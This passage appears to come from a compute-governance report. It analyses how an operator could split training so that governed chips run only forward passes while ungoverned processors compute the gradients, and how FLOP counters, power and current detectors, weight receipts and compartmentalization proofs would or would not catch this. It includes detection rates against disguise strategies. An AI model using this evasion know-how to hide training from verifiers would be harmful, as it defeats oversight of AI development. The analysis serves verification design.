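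CPUs inside governed servers have fast connections to the accelerators, so sending them activations would be easy. Many also have spare capacity. In Kurzynski and colleagues' tests, only 12.5 percent of the server's CPU cores were used during training. But the CPUs could contribute little. By the same peak speeds, the CPUs in 10,000 GH200s have about as much computing power as 30 of the GPUs. With unlimited governed forward passes, they could train as fast as about 45 GPUs.

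The 330-fold figure may overstate the gap for training. The GPU's speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the CPU's is probably for longer numbers, so a CPU using 16-bit numbers might be several times faster. Even a fourfold improvement would leave the GPU about 80 times as fast. A verifier can therefore leave CPUs out of monitoring with little risk, unless an operator has an enormous number of them. The backward pass for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 10,000 of these CPUs more than four years at their listed peak speed.

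### Forward passes on a physical device

One research method runs the forward pass on one device and computes the gradients on another. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) wanted to use physical systems other than conventional electronics as neural networks, because deep learning's energy needs increasingly limit its growth. Such a system can turn an input into an output, but it has no general way to calculate how each of its settings should change.

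In physics-aware training, the physical system produces the output, and an ordinary computer carries the error backward through a numerical model of the system. *Deep learning in light–matter interactions*, a review of the field, describes the same division of work. Because the computer uses the real output, it responds to the errors the system actually makes, including those the model doesn't predict.

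The accuracy of the gradients depends on how closely the numerical model matches the device. If the model mispredicts how the output responds to a setting, training can adjust that setting in the wrong direction. The computer still has to run the backward pass for the whole network, so the device can save at most the forward pass during training. Its main potential benefit comes after training, when it runs the network without the computer.

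Physics-aware training shows that the two passes of a training step can run on different machines. Splitting them between digital chips would avoid the method's main difficulty, because the ungoverned processors could use the exact weights and activations instead of an imitation. But the method was designed to train a new kind of hardware, not to speed up the computer that calculates the gradients, so it provides no evidence that the split would be worthwhile for large language models.

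### From small tests to frontier runs

The ratio of operations should carry over to frontier training because it depends on the shapes of the matrices, not on the number of chips. The ratio of times might not carry over, because Korthikanti and colleagues measured their 1.55 on one layer and eight chips, without the gradient exchanges that occur when many copies of a model train together. In a separate test with the 530-billion-parameter model, running eight copies on 2,240 A100s instead of one copy on 280 lengthened each step by only 3.5 percent, from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds. The increase could be larger in a frontier run, which can use tens of thousands of chips and may have a slower or busier network.

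Efficiency also varies between large runs. The largest models in Korthikanti and colleagues' tests used about 56 percent of the A100s' peak speed for operations that training requires. On more than a thousand newer GB200 chips, NVIDIA reports 23 percent for Cosmos3-Nano and 30 percent for the larger Cosmos3-Super. Most of the GB200s' theoretical capacity was therefore unused or went to other work such as recomputation. We can't tell from an operation count how much of that lost time belongs to each pass. Saving copies of the model also takes time, and letting training continue during each save shortened the total time by 4 percent for Nano and 9 percent for Super.

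Profiling can also change what it measures. On the MI300X, reading the hardware counters forced the chip to run its operations one at a time, so Kurzynski and colleagues measured times in separate runs. Counters read this way can't show how computation and communication overlap, and that overlap made the A100s' backward pass relatively fast. On the iPhone, timing each phase separately lengthened the training step by 2 to 8 percent. In a run on thousands of chips, small delays on one machine can hold up many others, and a test on a single server won't reveal this effect.

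The most important missing measurement is of training with the forward and backward passes split between two groups of chips. In all of the language-model timings, the same GPUs ran both passes and already had the activations in memory or could recompute them. A realistic test would send activations from one group of accelerators to another, return updated weights, and compare the result with the second group training alone. Without such a test, the measured ratios are best treated as estimates of how much time offloading the forward pass could save, before subtracting the time needed to move the data.

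## Training that consists mostly of forward passes

The gain limit of 1.5 applies when each token goes forward and backward through the model once, as in pretraining. Other ways of improving a model run it far more often than they update it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a task and may be trained on only some of them. If governed accelerators generate the attempts, they do most of the computation, and the division of chips in recent runs implies gain limits of roughly 4 to 5.5.

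### Generating attempts and learning from them

A common form of reinforcement learning for language models repeats four stages:

1. The model generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each task in a batch.
2. A checker scores every rollout, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one.
3. The training program subtracts the average score for the same task from each rollout's score. The result, the rollout's advantage, is positive for better attempts and negative for worse ones.
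4. The program runs the rollouts forward and backward through the model and updates the weights, so that tokens from better attempts become more likely.

Generation needs only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token. The update needs the full 6N, including a new forward pass, because inference has overwritten most of the activations by the time the scores arrive. If the model generates k tokens for each token it trains on, the total is 2kN + 6N. Generating on governed accelerators leaves 6N for the ungoverned processors, so

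gain limit = (2kN + 6N)/6N = 1 + k/3

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Total FLOP per trained token | Gain limit | Gain limit if governed chips also run the update's forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8N | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 14N | 2.33 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 38N | 6.33 | 9.5 |

The last column requires sending activations, with all the traffic that involves. The third column requires sending only text.

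*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same counts of 6N and 2N for a model with 124 million parameters. It notes that these counts omit attention over long sequences, padding, recomputation, evaluation, unused generations and work lost to restarts. Of these, k in the formula above includes only the unused generations. Full activation recomputation raises the update compute to 8N and lowers the limit to 1 + k/4. Low-rank adaptation cuts the update compute to about 4N and raises the limit to 1 + k/2. Training on the same rollouts several times lowers k.

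The formula also assumes that there are always enough governed accelerators, that scoring uses no ungoverned compute, and that chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed in generation as in training. The last assumption is usually wrong, and correcting it raises the limit.

Data transfer is a much smaller obstacle here than in pretraining. Each token takes a few bytes in a rollout, compared with about 13 MB for the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model. New weights have to be sent back to the machines generating rollouts, but they can arrive late. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model in *INTELLECT-2*, computing updates on a central cluster and generating rollouts on contributors' GPUs around the world. Sending out 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, and generation continued with slightly older weights in the meantime. In an earlier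 test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rollouts from weights up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones.

### Why runs generate more than they use

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore kept generating until they had a full batch of tasks with mixed results. According to *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), replacing the tasks that the model always fails requires sampling 1/(1 − p) times as many tasks, where p is the fraction it always fails. If all rollouts are the same length, this factor is k. Discarding three quarters of the tasks gives a k of 4, while a k of 16 requires discarding nearly 94 percent. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes an earlier sampling method that generates three times as many prompts as each batch uses, for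 a gain limit of 2.

Developers can also discard some of the attempts, or rollouts, at a single task. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) argues for this because generation scales better than updating. On eight A100s with a 3-billion-parameter model, generating 512 rollouts per GPU instead of 8 cut the time per token by a factor of 21, but updates ran out of memory above 32 rollouts per GPU. Xu and colleagues therefore generated a large group and trained on the subset whose scores varied most. When answers are scored only as right or wrong and there are enough of each, that subset is half successes and half failures.

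In tests on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the paper's method reached the ordinary method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Training on only the highest-scoring rollouts could do much worse, because the model got no examples of what to avoid.

Later papers use the same idea. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the same selection rule to models that use software tools. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) generates rollouts for every task, then selects whole tasks rather than individual rollouts. *GRPODropout* (2026) starts with eight rollouts per task and removes some before the update. If a method kept two of eight, k would be 4.

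A high k makes the gain limit look larger than the operator's real advantage, because an operator working alone could choose a method that needs less generation. If the model learns twice as much per trained token with a k of 16 as with a k of 1, an operator working alone would choose a k of 1 and use 8N per trained token. With governed generation and a k of 16, the operator would use 6N per trained token and the model would learn twice as much from each, so the real gain would be 2.67, not the limit of 6.33.

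The evidence on how much extra generation helps is mixed. In a test by Jaghouar and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved until they removed problems that were too easy or too hard for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that leaving tasks out of the update when all their rollouts got the same score raised the performance a run eventually reached. But varying the number of rollouts per task from 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed, made almost no difference.

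Some filters also reduce generation. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90 percent of the time. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a similar rule for problems the model always solves.

### How recent runs divided their chips

Developers report how many chips they assigned to generation and training more often than how many operations each took. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 GPUs for generation. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a smaller system with three servers for generation and one for training. The largest run with published figures is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection.

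| Run | GPUs generating | GPUs updating | Ratio | Gain limit from the chip split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 | 128 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| FlashNext-RL | 24 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 64 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Beam Model Technical Report | Up to 8,576 | Up to 1,920 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The last column assumes both groups of chips are equally busy. In the run by Khatri and colleagues, for example, an operator with only 16 ungoverned GPUs would have to split them between generation and updates. If governed chips did the generating, all 16 could run updates, and training would be five times as fast.

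These limits are higher than the formula gives for a small k because generation uses chips inefficiently. A model writes each rollout one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units are often idle. If generation is e times as efficient as training, the limit becomes 1 + k/(3e). With a k of 1, a ratio of four generation chips to each training chip would mean that generation was about a twelfth as efficient as training.

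Unusually, Jaghouar and colleagues report a ratio of FLOP. They put generation at 4.5 times the compute of training, which gives a gain limit of 5.5. The formula then gives a k of 13.5, or 18 with full recomputation. Filtering alone probably doesn't explain so much generation, so the figure may reflect the capacity of the chips rather than the operations they performed. The project also had an unusual supply of contributed GPUs, and the team welcomed filtering partly because it gave those GPUs more to do.

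Chip counts can be misleading when some chips sit idle. In *Olmo 3*, the chips running updates spent 75 percent of their time waiting for rollouts. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation took about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 times as much for the 32-billion-parameter model. The first ratio matches seven servers generating full-time and two updating for a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the larger model, with 20 servers generating and 8 updating, gives a ratio of 10 instead of 5.

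Other studies measure time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent of each step's time. In their own tests, the shares were 49 percent with ordinary responses and 58 percent with longer reasoning. If the same chips ran every stage, moving the rollouts elsewhere would make a step 2.0 times as fast when rollouts take 49 percent of the time, and 6.7 times as fast when they take 85 percent.

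Longer rollouts explain much of the variation. *Libra* (2026) reports that lengthening rollouts from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised generation time from 30 to 2,850 seconds, but training time only from 135 to 527 seconds. Some of the extra time is spent waiting, though. The longest tenth of the rollouts took more than half of the total rollout time, and a chip waiting for one slow rollout may do little arithmetic.

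When a task requires a model to act repeatedly, either rollouts or updates can take longer. In *PEARL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software, and rollouts took 81.8 percent of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training. But *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that updates took longer than generation with as few as four rollouts per task, which would put the gain limit below 2.

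The gain can be much larger if the model being trained is small and relies on a large one. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one. The larger model's answers provide the reward, but its weights never change. In a typical step of about 413 seconds, the larger model's rollouts took 300 seconds, judging them took 85, and updating the small model took 10. If the update were the only part that had to run on ungoverned processors, the step could be about 41 times as fast.

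### The gain for a whole model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, so its effect on a whole project depends on the relative size of the two stages. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used 20 percent as much compute as pretraining, while Khatri and colleagues put the figure at 3.75 percent.

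The balance has since shifted toward reinforcement learning. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, or up to 7.1 million GPU-hours, roughly 69 percent of the combined total.

The table below shows how much faster a whole project would be if the gain limit for reinforcement learning were 5. Each share is a fraction of the time the project would take on ungoverned processors alone.

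| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Gain if governed chips only generate rollouts | Gain if they also run pretraining's forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 31% | 69% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The third column is more realistic than the fourth because splitting pretraining would require moving enormous amounts of activation data. However, an operator who starts from an open-weight model can skip pretraining and get the full gain of 5.

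Suppose, as before, that 5 of the world's 100 units of AI compute are ungoverned and available to one operator. With 20 governed units for generation, the operator could run reinforcement learning as if it had 25 units, compared with 7.5 for pretraining. A verifier who cares about training after pretraining therefore has to worry about much smaller numbers of undeclared chips.

### Distillation and synthetic data

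In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher", which is often larger. If the teacher uses N_T parameters per token and the student N_S, each training token takes 2N_T FLOP for the teacher's forward pass and 6N_S for the student's training. Running the teacher on governed accelerators leaves only the student's share, so

gain limit = (2N_T + 6N_S)/6N_S = 1 + N_T/(3N_S)

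The limit is 1.33 for a teacher the same size as the student and 4.3 for one ten times larger. The formula includes one teacher forward pass each time the student trains on a token. If the student trains on the same teacher outputs four times, the second term falls to a quarter of its value, and the limit for the larger teacher falls to 1.83.

Distillation needs more data transfer than reinforcement learning if the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so sending a 2-byte probability for each would take about 300 KB per position, or about a fortieth of the 13 MB of activations in the pretraining example. Reflection reduced the transfer by sending the teacher's final hidden states instead and calculating the probabilities on the training chips.

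Reflection used a mixed method to combine two specialized versions of Beam. The student generated rollouts, one of the two teachers evaluated every token, and the student trained on the result. If the models are the same size and no rollouts are discarded, generation and evaluation take 2N each and the update takes 6N, so the gain limit is 1.67.

With synthetic data, the teacher generates the training text. The formula is the same if the student trains once on each generated token. If the teacher generates more text than the student uses, the second term grows in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large amount of it, took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget. Generating that data on governed chips would give a gain of at most 1.25, or 1.33 if the budget includes the generation.

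These limits leave out the largest benefit of distillation, which comes from the compute already spent on the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Because the two models were similar in size, the formula gives a gain limit of only 1.56, but training the student took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. An operator with access to a strong teacher could therefore produce a capable model with far fewer ungoverned chips than the gain limit suggests.

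This matters less if the rules already let the operator run the teacher on governed chips, because a slightly weaker copy then adds little capability, though the copy could run outside monitoring. A student can also outperform its teacher on some tasks. Reflection's merged model scored higher than its coding-specialist teacher on five of six coding benchmarks.

### Training without a backward pass

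Zeroth-order optimization estimates how to change a model's weights by running the model forward with slightly different weights. In its simplest form, it nudges all the weights in a random direction, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way, and measures the loss again. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along that direction, and the method moves the weights downhill along it.

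In the two-weight network from the first section, the slopes were 12 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Raising both weights by 0.01 gives a loss of 2.143, and lowering both by 0.01 gives 1.863. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 14, the sum of the two slopes. Backpropagation would have given each slope separately, but this test doesn't show which weight affects the loss more. Repeating it in many random directions eventually recovers both slopes.

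Each test takes two forward passes, or 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for an ordinary training step. But it provides far less information, because in a model with n weights, a random direction captures on average 1/n of the gradient's squared length. In the worst case, matching one ordinary gradient would take a number of tests proportional to n, as it would if each test changed a single weight.

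Evolution strategies are closely related. They create randomly altered copies of the model, score each copy on a task, and shift the weights toward the changes that scored well. They don't need a gradient, so they can use any score, such as whether a program passed its tests.

In practice, the amount of extra compute depends heavily on the task. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2017 that evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard reinforcement learning method to play Atari games, though skipping backpropagation offset part of the added compute. For language models, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a memory-saving zeroth-order method, in 2023. On a model with about 350 million parameters, they ran MeZO for 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary fine-tuning. With equal batch sizes, MeZO would use about 67 times as much compute.

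Both results are far better than the worst case, probably because adapting a trained model mostly requires changes along relatively few directions. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to adapt language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 altered copies of the model per step. Pretraining doesn't start from a trained model, so the model must learn nearly everything from its data. None of these results shows that either method could pretrain a frontier model with a reasonable amount of compute.

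The useful comparison here is between the method's inefficiency and the ratio of governed to ungoverned compute. A gain limit doesn't help, because governed chips could do nearly all the work and the ungoverned processors almost none. If a method needs 67 times as much compute as backpropagation, 95 governed units can do the work of about 1.4 units running backpropagation. That would add 28 percent to an operator's 5 ungoverned units. If only 0.1 units were ungoverned, the governed chips could do about 15 times as much fine-tuning as the ungoverned ones. A strict agreement should therefore define training as repeatedly changing a model's weights to improve it, whether or not the program runs a backward pass.

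### Whether training and inference remain separable

Barnett's proposed regime and interconnect limits both depend on distinguishing training from inference. MIRI bases its case for interconnect limits on the difference in network traffic between the two. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it estimates that each group of training chips exchanges about 10¹¹ bytes per second with other groups, mostly gradients, while a group of 72 chips running inference needs only about 10⁶ bytes per second.

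MIRI considers better distributed training the main threat to this distinction. In its test of DiLoCo, a method that synchronizes separate copies of a model only occasionally, traffic between servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because generating rollouts is inference. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts use the same software engines as deployed models, although the results must match the training program's calculations more closely. A bandwidth limit would still stop a large cluster of governed chips from running the updates. It could also delay new weights. At MIRI's suggested cap of 1 MB per second, sending the 62 GB of weights in Jaghouar and colleagues' run would take 17 hours, long enough for the central cluster to complete about 47 of its 22-minute steps. Rollouts from such old weights might be much less useful.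 In newer runs, Khatri and colleagues got the best results with a maximum lag of eight steps, and Beam's rollouts were on average five updates behind.

Other analysts expect the categories to become even harder to separate. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that the sum of pretraining and post-training compute leaves out a growing share of what makes models capable. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but the revoked US executive order did not. Neither counts the work of building reward models, which score rollouts when no simple checker exists. Distillation used to stay below a compute threshold also lacks the independent checks that Ansari found missing.

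Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take up an even larger share as models practice harder tasks, because fewer attempts will succeed. In the system that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, every GPU alternates between generating and training, so no chip is permanently dedicated to either.

Both sides have a point. Generating a token and computing a gradient are different calculations, and a verifier may be able to tell them apart. But the verifier can't tell from the calculation whether a generated answer will go to a customer or into a training batch. A meter that counted only the updates in Jaghouar and colleagues' run would miss about 82 percent of the compute, by their own ratio.

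Agreements could count rollouts, teacher outputs and reward scoring toward a model's training total, as the EU already does with synthetic data. This is straightforward when a developer generates text specifically for training, but harder when it later trains on answers it generated for customers, because the same forward passes served both purposes. Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, since developers can plan for them in advance and auditors can check them afterward. A threshold can serve that purpose even if some compute is counted imprecisely. A ban on training needs a firmer boundary, because miscounting ordinary inference as training could make a lawful service look like a violation.

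## What monitors on governed chips record when gradients are computed elsewhere

A monitor on a governed accelerator records only that accelerator's activity. If the operator runs the forward passes there and computes the gradients on ungoverned processors, a FLOP counter records a third of the operations in an ordinary pretraining run. Three studies from late 2026 recognize training or undeclared work from electrical signals, but none tested forward passes whose gradients are computed elsewhere. Checks on the data entering and leaving the governed chips look more promising, because those chips need a constant supply of new weights under this split.

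### What a FLOP counter misses

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP for the forward passes and 4ND for the gradients. If the governed chips run only the forward passes and their counter records 10²⁶ FLOP, the whole run has used 3 × 10²⁶. The undercount is larger if the ungoverned processors receive only the layer inputs and must repeat the forward pass. It is smaller with LoRA, which needs almost no weight gradients.

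| Where the work runs | Total FLOP executed | Share the counter records | Real total when the counter reads 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on governed chips | 6ND | All | 10²⁶ |
| Gradients elsewhere | 6ND | One third | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Gradients elsewhere, with the forward pass repeated there | 8ND | One quarter | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| LoRA, with gradients elsewhere | About 4ND | About half | About 2 × 10²⁶ |

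When a counter misses two thirds of a run, the missing 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP still have to run on ungoverned processors. The operator's capacity for ordinary pretraining therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.5, rather than tripling.

A verifier could multiply every reading by three or four to be safe, but that would inflate the readings for inference too. Forward passes through a model with 70 billion parameters use 10²⁶ FLOP over about 700 trillion tokens, whether those tokens come from a training set or from customers. So a limit low enough to catch the split run would also stop a busy inference service.

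### What legal thresholds count

Legal thresholds avoid this problem in principle because they apply to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, all 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example would count. But developers report the total themselves. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could provide an independent check. Other recent analyses describe the technique as impractical for frontier models.

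A counter on governed chips could show that a developer's declared compute was too low if it was below the counter's total for the run, but it could not confirm that the declaration was complete. If the developer computed the gradients elsewhere and declared 10²⁶ without them, the counter would also show 10²⁶, and both figures would be a third of the true total.

The total also depends on the legal definition of training. According to Epoch AI, the EU includes synthetic-data generation, so forward passes that generate a model's training text would count toward that model even if no governed chip computed a gradient. The total also changes with the choice between model and hardware FLOPs. A split run that repeats the forward pass uses 3 × 10²⁶ model FLOPs but 4 × 10²⁶ hardware FLOPs.

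### Tracing where the weights came from

The signed compute receipts in the flexible-guarantee design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues solve part of the counter's problem. In a split run, the chain of receipts would break at the first update, because the new weights would come from ungoverned processors that can't issue receipts. The verifier would learn that weights of unknown origin had entered the system, but not how many FLOP were missing.

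Those weights would be hard to pass off as training data because of their volume. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so sending a full copy to the governed side after each of the earlier example's roughly 3.75 million updates would move about 525 million GB. The 15 trillion tokens of training text take up about 60,000 GB at 4 bytes per token, nearly 9,000 times less.

To use this evidence, the verifier has to control what the accelerators can receive. In the strongest version of the design, which Petrie and Aarne call an "interlock", the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path. They suggest building it by modifying the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the network. The verifier then wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure around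 the hardware has to reveal tampering but doesn't have to prevent it.

Existing models have no receipts, so an agreement would need a list of older weights that operators may load. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the necessary hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer began work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, though an attacker might find it easier to separate from the accelerator.

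### Checking that the compute adds up

Compute accounting starts from a facility's total capacity rather than from individual results. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data center has done. The operator declares its workloads, and physically secured chips re-run some of them to check the declarations. If the declared work adds up to less than the estimated total, the verifier looks for the rest.

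An operator that didn't declare its forward passes would create a gap, but it might be small. If 5 percent of the world's AI compute is ungoverned, the forward passes for training that uses it take 2.5 of the 95 governed units, or 2.6 percent. If only 0.1 percent is ungoverned, the gap is about 0.05 percent of governed compute, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s worldwide. That is enough to count as the large-scale use that Baker and colleagues want to oversee, but far too little to show up in a rough estimate. The gap becomes harder to detect as ungoverned hardware gets scarcer, though it also represents less training.

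Power readings alone give only a rough estimate of how much computation a chip has done. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that power is the rate of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses, and a meter measures only the product. Total energy therefore puts only a weak limit on how much computation an uncooperative operator could have done, according to the paper. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work. Baker and colleagues still list predicting a given workload's expected efficiency and power draw as an open problem.

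If the operator declared the forward passes as inference, there would be no gap between the amount of work declared and the amount recorded. The verifier would then need other evidence that the declaration was false. The best evidence might be network traffic, since a chip that sends out 13 MB of activations per token produces far more traffic than one that sends text. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared workload.

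### September: the current of one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used patterns in the current drawn by an H200 to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Nearly all the useful variation was below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one in every 256 measurements, so a much slower sensor might be enough.

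The optimizer update made training stand out more than the forward or backward pass did. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that the update spends most of its time moving data through memory, so the current is quieter than during the other two phases. Every training recording in their data contained at least one complete update.

The researchers also tested whether an operator could disguise training as inference. Their strongest detector learned from some kinds of disguise and was tested on a kind it had not encountered. It detected at least 99 percent of training recordings for three of the four kinds. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule that checks for the brief drop in current during the update.

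The experiment did include forward passes on their own. In its inference recordings, chips repeatedly processed 512-token sequences at the training batch size, without generating text, and the classifier had to label this work as inference. But none of the recorded chips sent activations to another machine or received new weights after each batch. In a split training step, the optimizer update would happen on the ungoverned side, and the study doesn't give a detection rate for that arrangement.

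### October: the power of a whole data center

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from the power drawn by an entire facility, which a verifier could meter without access to individual chips. During a large training run, power rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once per second. It is high while the chips run the forward and backward passes, then drops by roughly 30 percent while they exchange gradients. The detector tracks this cycle even when its frequency changes, using a method developed for passive sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves.

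The tests used simulated power readings because operators keep facility-scale measurements private. Each simulation had one large workload using 90 percent of the AI power, with several small training and fine-tuning runs in the background. The detector classified the large workload as training or inference from five minutes of readings. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected every training run when the rhythm in the power draw was fairly steady and 96 percent when it varied most. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately.

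A basic meter was enough if it took at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent.

The detector also worked well against operators who tried to hide. In 43 of 46 tests, which covered eight hiding strategies, it caught at least 95 percent of five-minute periods. In the hardest case Kimpson and colleagues found, it caught only 27 percent of them, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 percent of the runs. In a small training experiment, hiding this well required 93 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

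The power signal in this study comes from chips alternating between calculation and communication. The simulation treats the forward and backward passes as a single period of high power, so it can't show how much each contributes. A single A100 drew about 370 watts during training, varying by only a few watts because it had no other chips to exchange gradients with.

The detector can also mistake other work for training. In a separate test, three classifiers labeled every simulated trace of an inference service as training when its requests arrived in regular waves. They also labeled as training at least 97 percent of traces from a workload that computed gradients but skipped the optimizer step. Kimpson and colleagues add that large batches of inference may produce a similar rhythm because they can repeat synchronized forward passes and data transfers. They did not simulate forward passes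 that supply gradient computation at another site, so the study doesn't establish whether such work would trigger an alarm.

### November: comparing the chip with its declaration

In a later study of the current drawn by a single H200, Kimpson's detector learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. This approach doesn't require examples of every prohibited activity.

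Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from 62 runs, using a transformer of only 168 million parameters as the AI workload. The declared work consisted of generating tokens, reading prompts (prefill) and sitting idle. The detector examined current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when at least three of five successive windows looked unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training. In a test that hid training among declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

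Kimpson doesn't attribute the signal to any part of the training step. The detector gave similar scores to training and to work unrelated to AI, so an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The detector also flagged training runs that discarded every weight update, which produce no new model. However, Kimpson counted a window as training in the detection rates only if it contained at least one complete optimizer step.

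Prefill tests the detector on forward passes alone, because reading a prompt requires no gradients. When Kimpson left prefill out of the declared work that the detector was trained on, it flagged every prefill window. When Kimpson included prefill, the detector flagged 1 of 170 windows, but it had been trained on those same windows. Its response therefore depended on whether the forward passes resembled the declared work. No recording included forward passes that supplied activations for gradients computed elsewhere.

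The same recordings give some reason for caution about the September classifier. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of it from the published data and tested them on prefill. The version trained only on ordinary recordings classified 2.4 percent of the prefill windows as training, while the version also trained on recordings of disguised training classified all of them that way. The rebuilt method was 91 percent accurate on the original data, compared with 97 percent for the original method, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a verifier who relied on the second version could accuse a lawful inference service of training.

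| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Current of one H200 | Simulated power of a data center | Current of one H200 |
| Source of the signal | Mainly the optimizer update | Alternating calculation and communication | Any difference from declared work |
| Forward passes alone | Tested, as the inference class | Only simulated inference, including regular waves of requests | Tested, as prefill |
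| Forward passes with gradients computed elsewhere | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Kimpson's method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When the detector learned from recordings of a single session, it flagged 29 percent of ordinary token generation on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording over several sessions. Inspectors should also watch the recordings being made, because if they include hidden training, the detector may learn to accept it. Inspectors should regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

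### Checking what each output depends on

A verifier can also examine what a chip's results depend on instead of how the chip behaves during a calculation. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* takes this approach. A workload is compartmentalized if it consists of separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a small amount of computation. The operator fixes its model weights and inference code in advance. It must then be able to reproduce any output using only the weights, the code, the recorded input and a limited amount of compute.

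Ordinary inference easily satisfies this condition. A customer's 10,000-token conversation with the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 40 KB of text, and reproducing the model's answers takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention. Reproducing a model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 billion times as much text and 4.5 billion times as much compute.

Dividing the training run into small pieces doesn't solve the operator's problem. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the verifier would have to accept either 140 GB of weights as an input or a repeat of all the training up to that point. The weights are 3.5 million times larger than the text of the conversation, and repeating the training would soon exceed any compute limit suited to inference.

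The same argument applies if the governed accelerators run only forward passes. After the first update, their activations depend on weights that the operator didn't fix in advance. The operator can't reproduce those activations from the original weights without importing the new ones or repeating the training. The activations are also much too large, since at 13 MB per token, 10,000 tokens produce 130 GB of output instead of a few kilobytes of text. The verifier therefore doesn't need to detect a backward pass or know where it happened. This follows from the definition, not from an experiment with a split training step.

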